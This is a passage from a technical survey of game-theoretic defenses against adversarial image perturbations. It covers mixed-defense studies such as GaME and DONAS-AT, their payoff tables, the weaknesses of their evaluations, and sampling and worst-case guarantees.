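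- Friendly adversarial training stops PGD early once the altered image fools the network, which helps to preserve clean accuracy. One of the two networks trained this way is a ResNet and the other a vision transformer.
- Trash is Treasure uses two networks. At prediction time it attacks the first network itself and gives the altered image to the second, which has trained on such images. There are two variants with different networks.
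- Two spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, have no protection beyond their unusual design.

Most of these defenses are weak on their own. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to about 8/255, the strongest of three attacks left the adversarially trained ResNet with 52% accuracy and BaRT-10 with 43.5%. The other seven defenses had accuracies between 0% and 26%.

Rathbun and colleagues then tested each defense on images altered to fool each of the others, starting with 1,000 images that all nine defenses classified correctly. On average across the 72 combinations, the altered images fooled the other defense only 21.6% of the time. The rate varied widely between combinations. Images made to fool BaRT-5 also fooled BaRT-1 96% of the time, while images made to fool BaRT-1 fooled the ResNet 0.4% of the time.

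Low transfer was the motive for mixing, but the DVERGE tests showed that it doesn't rule out perturbations that fool several networks at once. The game therefore needs attacks designed to find such perturbations.

### Attacks on two defenses at once

For the CIFAR-10 game, Rathbun and colleagues kept seven of the nine defenses, leaving out BaRT-10 and the less accurate variant of Trash is Treasure. They ran one attack on each defense and one on each of the 21 pairs, for a total of 28 attacks.

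The GaME paper uses AutoPGD to attack the non-random defenses. For BaRT and Trash is Treasure, it introduces MIME, an attack that averages the gradient over several random draws of the defense and adds momentum from earlier steps. The better variant of Trash is Treasure kept 68% accuracy under AutoPGD but only 10% under MIME.

The attack on pairs, AE-SAGA, follows a weighted sum of the two defenses' gradients and adjusts the weights as it goes. The payoff table shows why it matters. These are the results for one of the spiking networks and Trash is Treasure:

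| Target of the attack | Spiking network | Trash is Treasure | Coin flip between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 1.5% | 79.5% | 40.5% |
| Trash is Treasure | 80.8% | 9.8% | 45.3% |
| Both | 6.0% | 15.0% | 10.5% |

Choosing between these two defenses by coin flip is almost useless against the joint attack. It looks reasonable as long as the attacker targets one at a time, because attacks on one defense fooled the other only 10% to 17% of the time in the transfer test.

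### What the mixed defense looks like

Each entry in the payoff table is the accuracy of one defense on 800 images altered by one attack. Rathbun and colleagues kept another 200 images per attack for testing the result. If the defender draws one defense for each image, the equilibrium uses the ResNet 75% of the time, BaRT-5 16%, a spiking network 7% and the vision transformer 2%. The attacker mixes four attacks:

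| Target of the attack | Attacker's probability | ResNet | BaRT-5 | Spiking network | Vision transformer | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet and vision transformer | 61.8% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 56.0% | 39.3% | 57% |
| BaRT-5 and ResNet | 26.5% | 59.4% | 36.1% | 73.6% | 88.5% | 57% |
| ResNet and spiking network | 6.6% | 55.8% | 84.9% | 3.0% | 82.4% | 57% |
| ResNet | 5.1% | 50.3% | 86.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% | 57% |

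The mixture has the same accuracy under all four attacks, so the attacker gains nothing by favoring one. The ResNet alone guarantees 50% accuracy, and mixing raises that by seven points. The spiking network helps because it is more accurate than the ResNet under two of the attacks. An attack aimed at it reduces its accuracy almost to zero, but the defender uses it too rarely for this to lower the mixture's accuracy much.

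Accuracy depends on how often each defense is drawn. Drawing all seven equally often gave 49% on the test images, about the same as the ResNet alone. The equilibrium mixture gave 57%, close to the value calculated from the other 800 images.

### Letting several defenses vote

GaME can also treat a group of defenses as one pure strategy. The defender draws a group, runs all its members on the image, and returns the label with the most votes. With seven defenses and groups of up to five, there are 119 possible groups.

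Voting in groups of up to five raised the value of the restricted game from 57.2% to 62.3% and clean accuracy from 85.8% to 96.2%, above the ResNet's 81.9%. On the test images, robust accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 53.5% for drawing the groups with equal probability. The 63.5% is slightly inflated because it was the best of 14 voting setups on only 200 images, where the standard error is about 3.4 points.

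The larger table adds little computation because each network needs to classify each altered image only once. Classifying all 22,400 images with the seven defenses took most of 2.9 hours on one desktop graphics card, while scoring every possible group and solving the game took about five minutes. Generating the attacks took additional time.

The evaluation of groups of three or more defenses included no attack aimed at all their members. Rathbun and colleagues tried AE-SAGA on three defenses at once, but one of the spiking networks kept 45.5% accuracy, compared with 1.6% under the best attack against it. They concluded that AE-SAGA does not scale well beyond two defenses and used it only on pairs. Some of the apparent benefit of larger groups may therefore come from a lack of suitable attacks. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*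 describes a similar problem for networks that can answer from an intermediate layer, whose robustness looks too high when the attacker targets different exits from the ones the defender uses.

### Counting a refusal as a success

With detectors, a group outputs a label only if that label gets more votes than any other. If labels tie for first place, the group labels the image as adversarial. A group of two therefore labels an image as adversarial whenever its members vote for different labels.

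The April 2023 revision reports these robust accuracies:

| Dataset | Best single defense | Mixture | Mixture with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 63% | 82.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 11% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel photographs. Without detectors, the gains over the best single defense are 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on Tiny ImageNet. Detectors raise the gains to 37 and 46 points, but clean accuracy is then only 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 67.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

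The baseline for CIFAR-10 is uncertain because another table gives 52% for the same single defense. That figure is not directly comparable because it covers only images that every defense classified correctly before the attack. In the paper's first version, the same model scored 50% on images chosen without this condition, and mixing and voting added 13.5 points instead of 18.

The revised figure for the Tiny ImageNet mixture is more plausible than the original figures. The first version gave a value of 36.9% for drawing one defense at a time, but the value calculated from its own payoff table and probabilities is 25%.

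The last column of the table also differs from the other two because it counts an attack as failed if the detector refuses to answer, so 82.3% is the share of altered images that did not produce a wrong label. In the game with classifiers A and B, choosing between them by coin flip gives the right label half the time, while a detector built from both scores 100% by refusing every altered image.

GaME's linear program maximizes only robust accuracy, so it doesn't limit how often the defense refuses legitimate images. A detector that refused every image would have perfect robust accuracy and zero clean accuracy. Adding Šilhavý's limit on false alarms as a constraint would fix this.

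Detectors also require a different attack, because the attacker has to make the networks agree on the same wrong label. In the journal version of *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts*, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) describe one that starts with an ordinary joint attack. If that fails, it tries to push the networks toward each wrong label that any of them gave. On a Tiny ImageNet detector made of undefended networks, robust accuracy was 83% under the ordinary joint attack and 0% under the new one.

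### What one more round would test

GaME's robust accuracy is its lowest accuracy over the attacks in the study, so it estimates the value of the restricted game, w. Without double oracle's bounds L and U, w provides no guarantee against other attacks. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2026) has the same limit. It uses a finite game for classifiers that output a set of possible labels, and its proof that these sets contain the right label often enough covers only an adversary within the defined attack space.

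The first version's payoff table shows how much a single round can change. If Rathbun and colleagues had used only the seven attacks on individual defenses, solving the game would have given a mixture of 62% ResNet, 30% BaRT-5 and 8% vision transformer, which guarantees at least 64% accuracy against those attacks. The joint attack on BaRT-5 and the ResNet would reduce this mixture's accuracy to 55%.

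The next round on the full table would attack the final mixture. None of the 28 attacks accounts for the defender's probabilities or targets all four defenses in the mixture. The new search should also include ARC and the Lattice Climber Attack, which were designed for random mixtures.

Using more random draws in the existing attacks would probably lower the mixture's accuracy too. In the game, MIME averages 10 draws per step and AE-SAGA four. With 50 draws, MIME cut BaRT-5's accuracy from 15.5% to 8.2%. BaRT-5's accuracy was 36% under the joint attack with the ResNet. If more draws reduced that to 16% and left the other accuracies unchanged, the mixture would lose about three more percentage points.

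The defender would train a classifier on images altered by the attacker's four attacks, in their equilibrium proportions. The classifier would probably score far above 57% on those images, but it might be easy to fool with a new attack, as was the network that Pinot and colleagues added to their mixture. It would take further rounds to find out whether the classifier improved the mixture.

### A stronger model and a stronger attacker

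The 2025 version provides some evidence on both sides. Its best new defense is a Wide ResNet trained on adversarial examples, with extra training images from a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 it kept 70% accuracy by itself, seven points more than the 2023 mixture without detectors. As with d3 in the three-by-three example, finding one better defense helped more than mixing the earlier ones.

Mahmood and colleagues added this model to the game and used 64 attacks. The mixture with detectors reached a robust accuracy of 88%, 18 points above the new model alone, but its clean accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 96.3% for the new model. On Tiny ImageNet, the mixture with detectors had a robust accuracy 27 points higher than the best single model's and a clean accuracy about eight points lower. Without detectors, the average of clean and robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 49.3% for the best mixture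 and 47.3% for the best single model, so most of the improvement came from the detectors' ability to refuse inputs.

GaME then considers an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image. In the original payoff table, the attacker has to use the same attack on every image. Suppose there are two images and two attacks, and each attack fools the defense on a different image. Using either attack on both images leaves 50% accuracy, but choosing the right attack for each image leaves 0%.

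To prepare for this attacker, the defender chooses the probabilities λ that minimize

(1/N) Σ over i of max over k of [1 − (Rᵢλ)ₖ],

where N is the number of images and (Rᵢλ)ₖ is the mixture's chance of classifying image i correctly after attack k. The maximum now stands inside the sum because the attacker chooses again for every image. The problem is still convex, so the defender doesn't risk getting stuck at a poor local solution. Mahmood and colleagues solve it with a gradient method that takes fewer than ten steps.

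The best mixtures did much worse against this attacker, even though it needs no new perturbations. With detectors, the average of clean and robust accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76% on CIFAR-10. If clean accuracy stayed at 89.1%, robust accuracy dropped from 88% to about 63%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average fell from 56.6% to 46.8%, below the 50% a detector would get by refusing every image.

The mixtures still beat choosing defenses or groups with equal probability, by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on Tiny ImageNet. But Mahmood and colleagues left single models out of this comparison, arguing that researchers don't usually design or test them for such an attacker. This reason is weak because AutoAttack, a common test for single models, also counts an image as fooled if any of its attacks succeeds.

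In the earlier test, where the attacker used one attack for all images, the Wide ResNet's average was 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on Tiny ImageNet, both higher than the mixtures' scores against the stronger attacker. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have to drop from 70% to below 56% for its average there to fall to 76%. Nobody outside the team seems to have tested the mixtures, and a simple first test would be to run the per-image attack on the Wide ResNet alone.

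## Double oracle inside neural network training: DONAS-AT (2024)

DONAS-AT (double oracle neural architecture search for adversarial training) trains new classifiers and new attacks against each solution of the payoff table, as double oracle requires, whereas GaME stopped after solving one table. DONAS-AT beat a single network of the same kind in every published test, but the attacks in those tests may have been much too weak to evaluate a mixture of classifiers.

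### From a proposal to image generators

The idea goes back at least to *Adversarial Machine Learning with Double Oracle* (Wang, 2019), a two-page proposal to treat the learner and the attacker as players in a zero-sum game and solve it with double oracle. Aung, Wang and colleagues first applied the algorithm to generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *DO-GAN* (2021). GANs also have two opponents, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones.

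DO-GAN runs the double oracle loop with trained networks as strategies and their losses against each other as payoffs. In one CIFAR-10 run, the generator and discriminator mixtures each put all their weight on the newest network after five rounds, so mixing had not yet helped. When the run ended after 288 rounds, each mixture used seven of its ten stored networks, and the most likely generator had a probability of 54%.

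The usual measure for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the images resemble real ones more closely. DO-GAN reached 16.6. Ordinary training of the same design reached 24.8 after 300 passes through the data and 21.3 after 500, so the 300-pass comparison exaggerates the gain. DO-GAN still had the lower FID after the ordinary training's 500 passes, and it used 119 GPU-hours compared with 143 for those passes.

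### Deleting stored networks

Storing every network soon fills the memory, so once either side has more than ten, DO-GAN deletes the one with the lowest probability in the current equilibrium. Deleting a network with zero probability does not disturb that equilibrium, although the network might have become useful later. If the lowest probability is small but positive, the deleted network may already be essential to the equilibrium.

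This can fail in the three-by-three game if the attacker can store only two attacks. At the full equilibrium, the attacker uses a3 7% of the time, so the rule deletes it. Solving the smaller table returns the defender to the round 3 mixture of 38% d1 and 62% d2, and a3 is again the best reply. The algorithm therefore keeps adding and deleting a3 without ever finishing. The proof that double oracle terminates relies on never discarding a strategy.

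Aung and colleagues had the same problem. In a small test where the generator had to reproduce eight clusters of points, training did not converge with a limit of five networks, because the algorithm repeatedly added mediocre networks and deleted them again. It converged in 0.56 GPU-hours with a limit of ten and in 1.00 GPU-hours with a limit of fifteen.

They also tried keeping only two networks per side, with a penalty for changing weights that had mattered in the previous round. This gave a lower FID than pruning for three of the four GAN designs on CIFAR-10. DONAS-AT nevertheless uses pruning, with the same limit of ten.

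### Architecture search as the defender's oracle

The classifiers in DONAS-AT come from a search for robust network designs. *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) begins with one large network in which each connection contains every candidate operation, such as different kinds of convolution and pooling. Each connection outputs a weighted average of the operations' results, so gradient descent can adjust the importance of each operation along with the network's ordinary weights. At the end, the search keeps only the most important operation at each connection.

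To favor robust designs, AdvRush adds a penalty to the loss:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖

Here z is a unit vector that follows the sign of the gradient at each pixel, as in the one-step attack, and h is the distance moved, set to 1.5. The penalty is large when the gradient changes a lot over that distance, which means the loss curves sharply around the image. Mok and colleagues argue that an attacker can raise the loss more easily where it curves sharply. They give the penalty a weight of 0.01 and apply it in the last 10 of 60 passes through the data.

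The resulting network has 4.2 million parameters. After adversarial training with seven-step PGD, it had 53.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. PDARTS, a design from a similar search without the penalty, had 51.3%, and ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters, had 45.9%.

This search is an odd best-response oracle because it ignores the opponent's current mixture of attacks, which in the published algorithm affects only the training that follows the search. A practical argument for leaving attacks out of the search is that when Mok and colleagues used adversarial examples in place of the penalty, the resulting networks kept only 46% to 49% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

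### One round of DONAS-AT

In *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*, Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024) start with one AdvRush network and an "attack" that changes nothing. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Search for a new classifier architecture with AdvRush.
2. Compute new perturbations of the training images against classifiers drawn from the current mixture, and store them as a new attack.
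3. Fine-tune the new classifier on images altered by stored attacks, drawn from the current mixture of attacks.
4. Fill the empty cells of the payoff table with the cross-entropy loss of each classifier under each attack.
5. Solve the table by linear program for both mixtures, and delete the least-used strategies if a side has more than ten.
6. Stop if neither new strategy improves on the current equilibrium by more than a threshold. The threshold is 0.005 in the version for GANs, and Aung and colleagues do not give a separate one for classifiers.

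The attack in step 2 repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g), −ε, ε),

where δ is the perturbation and g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over classifiers drawn from the mixture. Averaged gradients can miss the best attack on a random choice of classifiers, as the two-pixel example showed. The update is also coarse. Each step is as large as the limit itself, so a pixel change that starts at zero can only ever be −ε, 0 or +ε.

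This update comes from "free" adversarial training, a fast method that uses each gradient computation to improve both the perturbation and the network, so the attack adapts as the network learns. DONAS-AT separates the two updates. Its published algorithm fine-tunes the new classifier on stored perturbations, without generating fresh attacks against it. New attacks may therefore fool the classifier easily, as with the network that Pinot and colleagues added to their mixture. Without fresh attacks during fine-tuning, the high scores below are hard to explain unless the test attacks were weak.

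A separate problem with using loss in the payoff table is that it can lead the defender to choose a less accurate network. Suppose one network always gives the correct class a probability of 40% and some wrong class 50%. Another gives the correct class 99% on seven images out of ten and 1% on the other three. The first network gets every image wrong and the second gets 70% right, but their average losses are 0.92 and 1.39, so a defender who minimizes loss would choose the first.

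*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a related argument for training against a proper substitute for classification error. The payoff table doesn't need a substitute, because a linear program works as well with accuracies as with losses. GaME's table, for example, contains accuracies.

### The results

Aung and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with four V100 graphics cards. They report training times for GANs but not for classifiers. The complete GAN version took 32 GPU-hours with up to five networks per side and 54 with up to ten. For classifiers, they report these robust accuracies:

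| Dataset | Attack | Single AdvRush network | DONAS-AT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One step | 60.87% | 62.31% | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 53.07% | 59.57% | 6.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 52.80% | 57.20% | 4.40 |
| SVHN | One step | 94.95% | 95.91% | 0.96 |
| SVHN | PGD, 20 steps | 91.14% | 91.40% | 0.26 |
| SVHN | PGD, 100 steps | 90.48% | 91.83% | 1.35 |
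| Tiny ImageNet | One step | 25.20% | 28.11% | 2.91 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD, 20 steps | 23.58% | 26.30% | 2.72 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD, 100 steps | 22.93% | 24.10% | 1.17 |

DONAS-AT is ahead in every row of the table. But on CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered the single network's accuracy by 0.3 points and DONAS-AT's by 2.4. On Tiny ImageNet, the drops were 0.7 and 2.2 points. Twenty steps were clearly too few to test DONAS-AT, and nothing in the table suggests that 100 were enough.

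On SVHN, DONAS-AT's accuracy rose by 0.4 points when the attack went from 20 to 100 steps, while ResNet-18's fell from 69.5% to 46.1%. An attacker who keeps the most damaging perturbation found along the way can't do worse by taking more steps. The increase for DONAS-AT is small, and chance could account for some of it, but it suggests that the attack was not close to a best response.

The SVHN scores look suspicious even for the single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag's adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 53.6% accuracy on SVHN under PGD with nearly the same limit, while the AdvRush network kept 91%. Mok and colleagues suggest that a robust architecture may be enough on an easy dataset. According to the supplement to *AdvRush*, the network also stayed ahead of its rivals against up to 1,000 PGD steps. But more steps don't help when the gradients are misleading, so an attack that doesn't use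 gradients would be a better check.

### What the test attack may have missed

Aung and colleagues describe the test as PGD on "the model", without specifying how the attack treats a mixture of several networks. That choice could account for the whole gain at 20 steps. Mok and colleagues measured how well attacks on one network carry over to others. On images altered to fool the AdvRush network, that network had 53.1% accuracy and PDARTS had 65.2%. A defender who chose between the two by coin flip would average 59.2% against an attacker who targeted only AdvRush. This is close to DONAS-AT's 59.6%, although neither network came from double oracle.

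This calculation shows that an inadequate attack could produce a result as high as Aung and colleagues', though it doesn't show that they attacked only one network. ARC took 14 to 20 points off two-network mixtures, and a loss of five points would eliminate DONAS-AT's lead on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD.

### Equilibrium or just more networks?

Even if the gain is real, the equilibrium may contribute little to it. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, choosing at random among separately trained networks gained 2.7 to 3.8 points over a single network, without any game between attacks and defenses. DONAS-AT gained 4.4 points, which is not much more. Running the same stored networks with equal probabilities would have shown how much the linear program contributes, but Aung and colleagues report no such test for classifiers.

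They did run something close to it for GANs. These are the FID scores with up to five generators, where lower is better:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 10.87 | 15.10 |
| Several, fine-tuned independently | 10.62 | 15.21 |
| Several, each fine-tuned on what the others miss | 9.27 | 13.85 |
| The same, weighted by the equilibrium | 9.06 | 12.36 |
| Full double oracle, with several discriminators | 8.93 | 11.18 |

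On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning each generator to cover what the earlier ones had missed. Weighting by the equilibrium accounted for only 0.21 of the total gain of 1.94. On Tiny ImageNet it accounted for 1.49 of 3.92, so the equilibrium can matter, at least for generating images. Classifiers might behave differently, because their opponent searches for a weakness they all share.

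In the journal version, Aung, Wang and colleagues (2025) added more GAN experiments, including one on defects in semiconductor wafers. They left the classifier results unchanged, and still did not test an attack designed for the mixture or compare equal probabilities with equilibrium ones.

### How single networks compare

The top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a single adversarially trained network with 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. DONAS-AT's robust accuracy of 57.2% is 16.5 points lower, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

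The difference in attacks favors DONAS-AT. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test. For the seven networks that Mok and colleagues tested, accuracy was 2.3 to 2.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. A similar drop would leave DONAS-AT with between 54% and 55%. That estimate is probably too high, since AutoAttack, like PGD, wasn't designed for random mixtures.

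The leaderboard's winner has the advantage of size and training data, with 94 layers and 300 million synthetic training images in addition to CIFAR-10's own 50,000. Among RobustBench entries trained without extra or synthetic images, the highest robust accuracy is 58.1%, from a wide 34-layer network. A ResNet-18 trained without such images reaches 52.5%. If the estimate for DONAS-AT is right, its mixture of small networks would fall between these two. Ten networks with 4.2 million parameters each would total 42 million, nearly four times as many as one ResNet-18.

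The training recipe that DONAS-AT adapted is also old. The entry for free adversarial training scores 41.5% with a large network. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% under AutoAttack for a newer fast method with a ResNet-18. A double oracle loop built on current training methods might do considerably better than DONAS-AT, because the recipe strongly affects how well the networks can perform.

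Aung and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for DONAS-AT, so the amount of accuracy it loses on ordinary images is unknown. In *VanillaBench*, robust CIFAR-10 models were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

RobustBench excludes mixed defenses but includes deterministic ensembles, and one that combines two networks ranks sixth. Its clean accuracy of 95.2% is higher than the top-ranked model's, but its robust accuracy is four percentage points lower.

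Attacks tailored to a defense can also lower the scores of single networks. One entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to it lowered this to 73.1%. Another fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when the evaluators used perturbations made against the model it was based on. These corrections are about as large as DONAS-AT's lead over the single AdvRush network.

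### Work since DONAS-AT

No later work seems to have trained image classifiers with a full double oracle loop. The closest recent example, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), solves a small game in which each player chooses between a defended and an undefended model, and neither can add new models. The attacker uses its chosen model to prepare the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, both players always choose the defended model. On ImageNet, the defender's best strategy is to use the undefended model 22% of the time, which makes it harder for the attacker to guess which model it faces.

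Double oracle has also been applied to other problems. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses it to plan the protection of natural resources against an adversary modeled by a diffusion model. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) combines an exact oracle for the attacker with a learned one for the defender, and stops when the value of the restricted game levels off. Because nothing bounds the learned oracle's error, the paper calls the result an "empirical equilibrium". That term fits DONAS-AT better than Aung and colleagues' claim that both oracles have found their best responses when the algorithm stops.

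## Guarantees against attacks outside the computed set

DONAS-AT stops when it finds no better classifier and no better attack. The robustness of its mixture of classifiers to untried attacks depends on how well it searches for attacks. If the search always finds an attack whose strength is within a known bound of the best attack's, the mixture has a guarantee against every attack the threat model allows.

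### What the stopping test guarantees

Suppose double oracle ends with a mixed defense whose accuracy is at least w against every attack in the table. Let L* be its accuracy under the strongest attack within the rules, such as the strongest one that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. The attacker's oracle may miss this attack. Assume only that it comes within ε of it, so that the accuracy L′ under the attack it returns is at most L* + ε. (This ε is the oracle's error, not the limit on pixel changes.) If the oracle found no improvement on the attacks in the table, L′ is also at least w. Therefore

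w ≤ L′ ≤ L* + ε, and so L* ≥ w − ε.

No permitted attack can push the accuracy below w − ε, whether or not anyone has found it. If the algorithm ignores improvements smaller than some tolerance, the guaranteed accuracy drops by that tolerance too.

This argument doesn't depend on the defender's oracle. A poor search for defenses may miss a better mixture, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee for the mixture already found.

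Without a bound on ε, the error could be as large as w, and the guarantee would then be only that accuracy is at least zero. Nobody has a useful bound for PGD on neural networks, and the averaged-gradient attack on random mixtures was off by at least 14 points in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests. Training a new attacker against the finished defense, as Liang and colleagues did for robots, can reveal that ε is large but can't prove that it is small.

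### A fourth attack

The three-by-three example ended with an equilibrium mixture of 9% d1, 15% d2 and 76% d3, which guarantees 40.4% against a1, a2 and a3. Suppose there is a fourth attack, a4, which leaves d1 and d2 with 30% accuracy and d3 with 5%. The mixture's accuracy under a4 is

0.091 × 0.30 + 0.145 × 0.30 + 0.764 × 0.05 = 0.109.

The guarantee falls from 40.4% to 10.9%. An oracle that missed a4 had an error of 29.5 points, which is exactly the amount lost.

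The table compares the equilibrium mixture with d3 alone and with the mixture from round 4, which double oracle abandoned when it found d3.

| Defense | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture | 40.4% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 10.9% |
| d3 alone | 40% | 40% | 45% | 5% |
| 60% d1, 40% d2 | 48% | 34% | 34% | 30% |

The abandoned mixture still guarantees 30% when a4 is included. No mixture of the three defenses can guarantee more, because each achieves at most 30% against a4. About 10 of the 29.5 points were therefore unavoidable once a4 existed. The other 19 were lost because the equilibrium relied so heavily on d3.

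The defender could not have known this from the first three columns. Spreading the probability more evenly is not a reliable precaution, since a different fourth attack might have fooled d1 and d2 but not d3.

### Error from a limited number of images

The entries in a payoff table are estimates too, because researchers measure accuracy on a sample of images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be off. If a defense has a true accuracy of μ and the test uses n independent images, the probability that the measured accuracy differs from μ by t or more is at most

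2 · exp(−2nt²).

To see why, let Xᵢ be 1 if the defense classifies image i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the measured accuracy is too high by t or more is at most exp(−snt) times the average of exp(s · Σ(Xᵢ − μ)), for any positive s. Because the images are independent, this average is a product of n equal factors. The logarithm of each factor is zero and has zero slope at s = 0, and its second derivative is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which is never more than 1/4. Each factor is therefore at most exp(s²/8), and choosing s = 4t gives a bound of exp(−2nt²). Allowing for errors in the other direction doubles this bound.

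Setting the probability to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 1,000 images, this is a margin of 4.3 percentage points either way. Using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images reduces it to 1.4 points. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any accuracy and any sample size. For an accuracy near 50%, the normal approximation gives a margin of 3.1 points with 1,000 images.

These margins apply to one entry. For all the entries in a table to be within their margins at once, the 5% has to cover all of them. GaME's first table had 196 entries, each based on 800 images, so the margin is 4.8 points for a single entry and 7.5 points if it has to hold for all 196 at once. Mixing raised the guaranteed accuracy by only seven points, so it is important to check the result on a separate set of test images, as Rathbun and colleagues did.

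With a sampling margin of t, the guarantee becomes w − ε − t. Using more test images reduces t but not ε. The calculation assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images.

### Approximate training against a known list

If the attacker has only a short list of attacks, the defender can test them all and ε is zero. The remaining difficulty is training a good defense. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) proves that a method for approximately solving the average case is enough to approximately solve the worst case. Its main example is a set of m ways to corrupt an image.

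The algorithm starts with equal weights on the corruptions and repeats three steps:

1. Train a new network on images corrupted in proportion to the current weights.
2. Measure its loss under each corruption.
3. Make each weight proportional to exp(η × the total loss under that corruption so far), where η is a small constant.

After T rounds, the mixed defense draws one of the T networks with equal probability.

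Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that some mixture of networks keeps the loss at or below τ under every corruption. Suppose also that training always gets within a factor α of the lowest possible weighted loss. The algorithm's mixture then has an expected loss of at most

ατ + √(2 ln m / T)

under every corruption on the list.

The proof combines two facts. First, a mixture that achieves τ under every corruption also achieves it under any weighted average of them, so the network trained in each round has a weighted loss of at most ατ. Second, because the updates keep shifting weight toward the corruptions that have caused the most loss, a standard result shows that the average weighted loss can fall below the average loss under the worst single corruption by at most the square-root term. Chen and colleagues note that the result also holds if training is within a fixed amount of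 the optimum instead of a fixed factor.

The square-root term shrinks slowly as networks are added. With four corruptions and 50 networks it is 0.24, a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,100 networks. With a million corruptions, the same reduction would take only ten times as many networks, but all million corruptions would have to be tested in every round.

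Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with four sets of four corruptions, each set including the unaltered image. One set changed the background, one shrank the digit, one shifted pixel values at random, and one combined corruptions from the others. The table gives the cross-entropy loss under the worst corruption in each set after 50 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Background | Shrinking | Pixel values | Combined |
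|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Random choice among single-corruption networks | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Equal weights throughout | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Updated weights, one corruption per image | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Updated weights, all four versions of each image | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Most of the improvement came from training on all the corruptions at once. The third and fourth rows differ only in the weight updates, which helped considerably with backgrounds but hardly at all with pixel values. Choosing at random among specialists was the worst approach in every set, because each specialist did badly on corruptions it had not been trained on.

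The theorem does not strictly apply to these results because it requires losses between 0 and 1, and the losses here exceed 1. It also requires a known α, which neural network training does not provide, so Chen and colleagues assume one.

Averaging the networks' predictions instead of drawing one network at random lowered the worst-case loss from 1.31 to 0.34 for backgrounds and from 1.25 to 0.19 for pixel values. Cross-entropy is convex in the prediction, so the loss of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the networks' separate losses. The same guarantee therefore covers the ensemble, but it requires running all 50 networks on each image. Accuracy is not convex in this way, so a majority vote can do worse than a random draw under attack.

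The experiments tested every network on the corruptions in its own training set. Neither they nor the theorem cover a fifth corruption.

### Learning when the allowed attacks are unknown

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) start with a learner who does not know which changes the attacker may make but has a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labeled input, the oracle either returns an allowed change that fools the classifier or correctly reports that none exists. In the terms used above, its error is zero on every input.

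Their simplest algorithm goes through the training inputs and calls the oracle to attack the current classifier on each. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm stores the altered input with its correct label and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. Like double oracle, it keeps every attack it finds.

The theorem covers classifiers with two labels and assumes that some classifier in the chosen class withstands every allowed attack. To reach an error rate of at most γ under attack with probability 1 − δ, the number of training inputs has to be proportional to

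(d + ln(1/δ)) / γ,

and the number of oracle calls is at most d times that. Here d is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force even the best learner to make when the learner sees the right answer after each guess.

For example, a classifier might answer +1 for numbers up to some cutoff and −1 above it. If there are a million possible cutoffs, a learner can guess using the middle of the remaining range, so each mistake rules out half the candidates and the dimension is about 20. Ignoring constants, achieving an error rate of 5% with 95% probability takes about 460 training inputs and 9,200 oracle calls. If the cutoff can be any real number, the dimension is infinite. Montasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn such a class from a perfect attack oracle alone.

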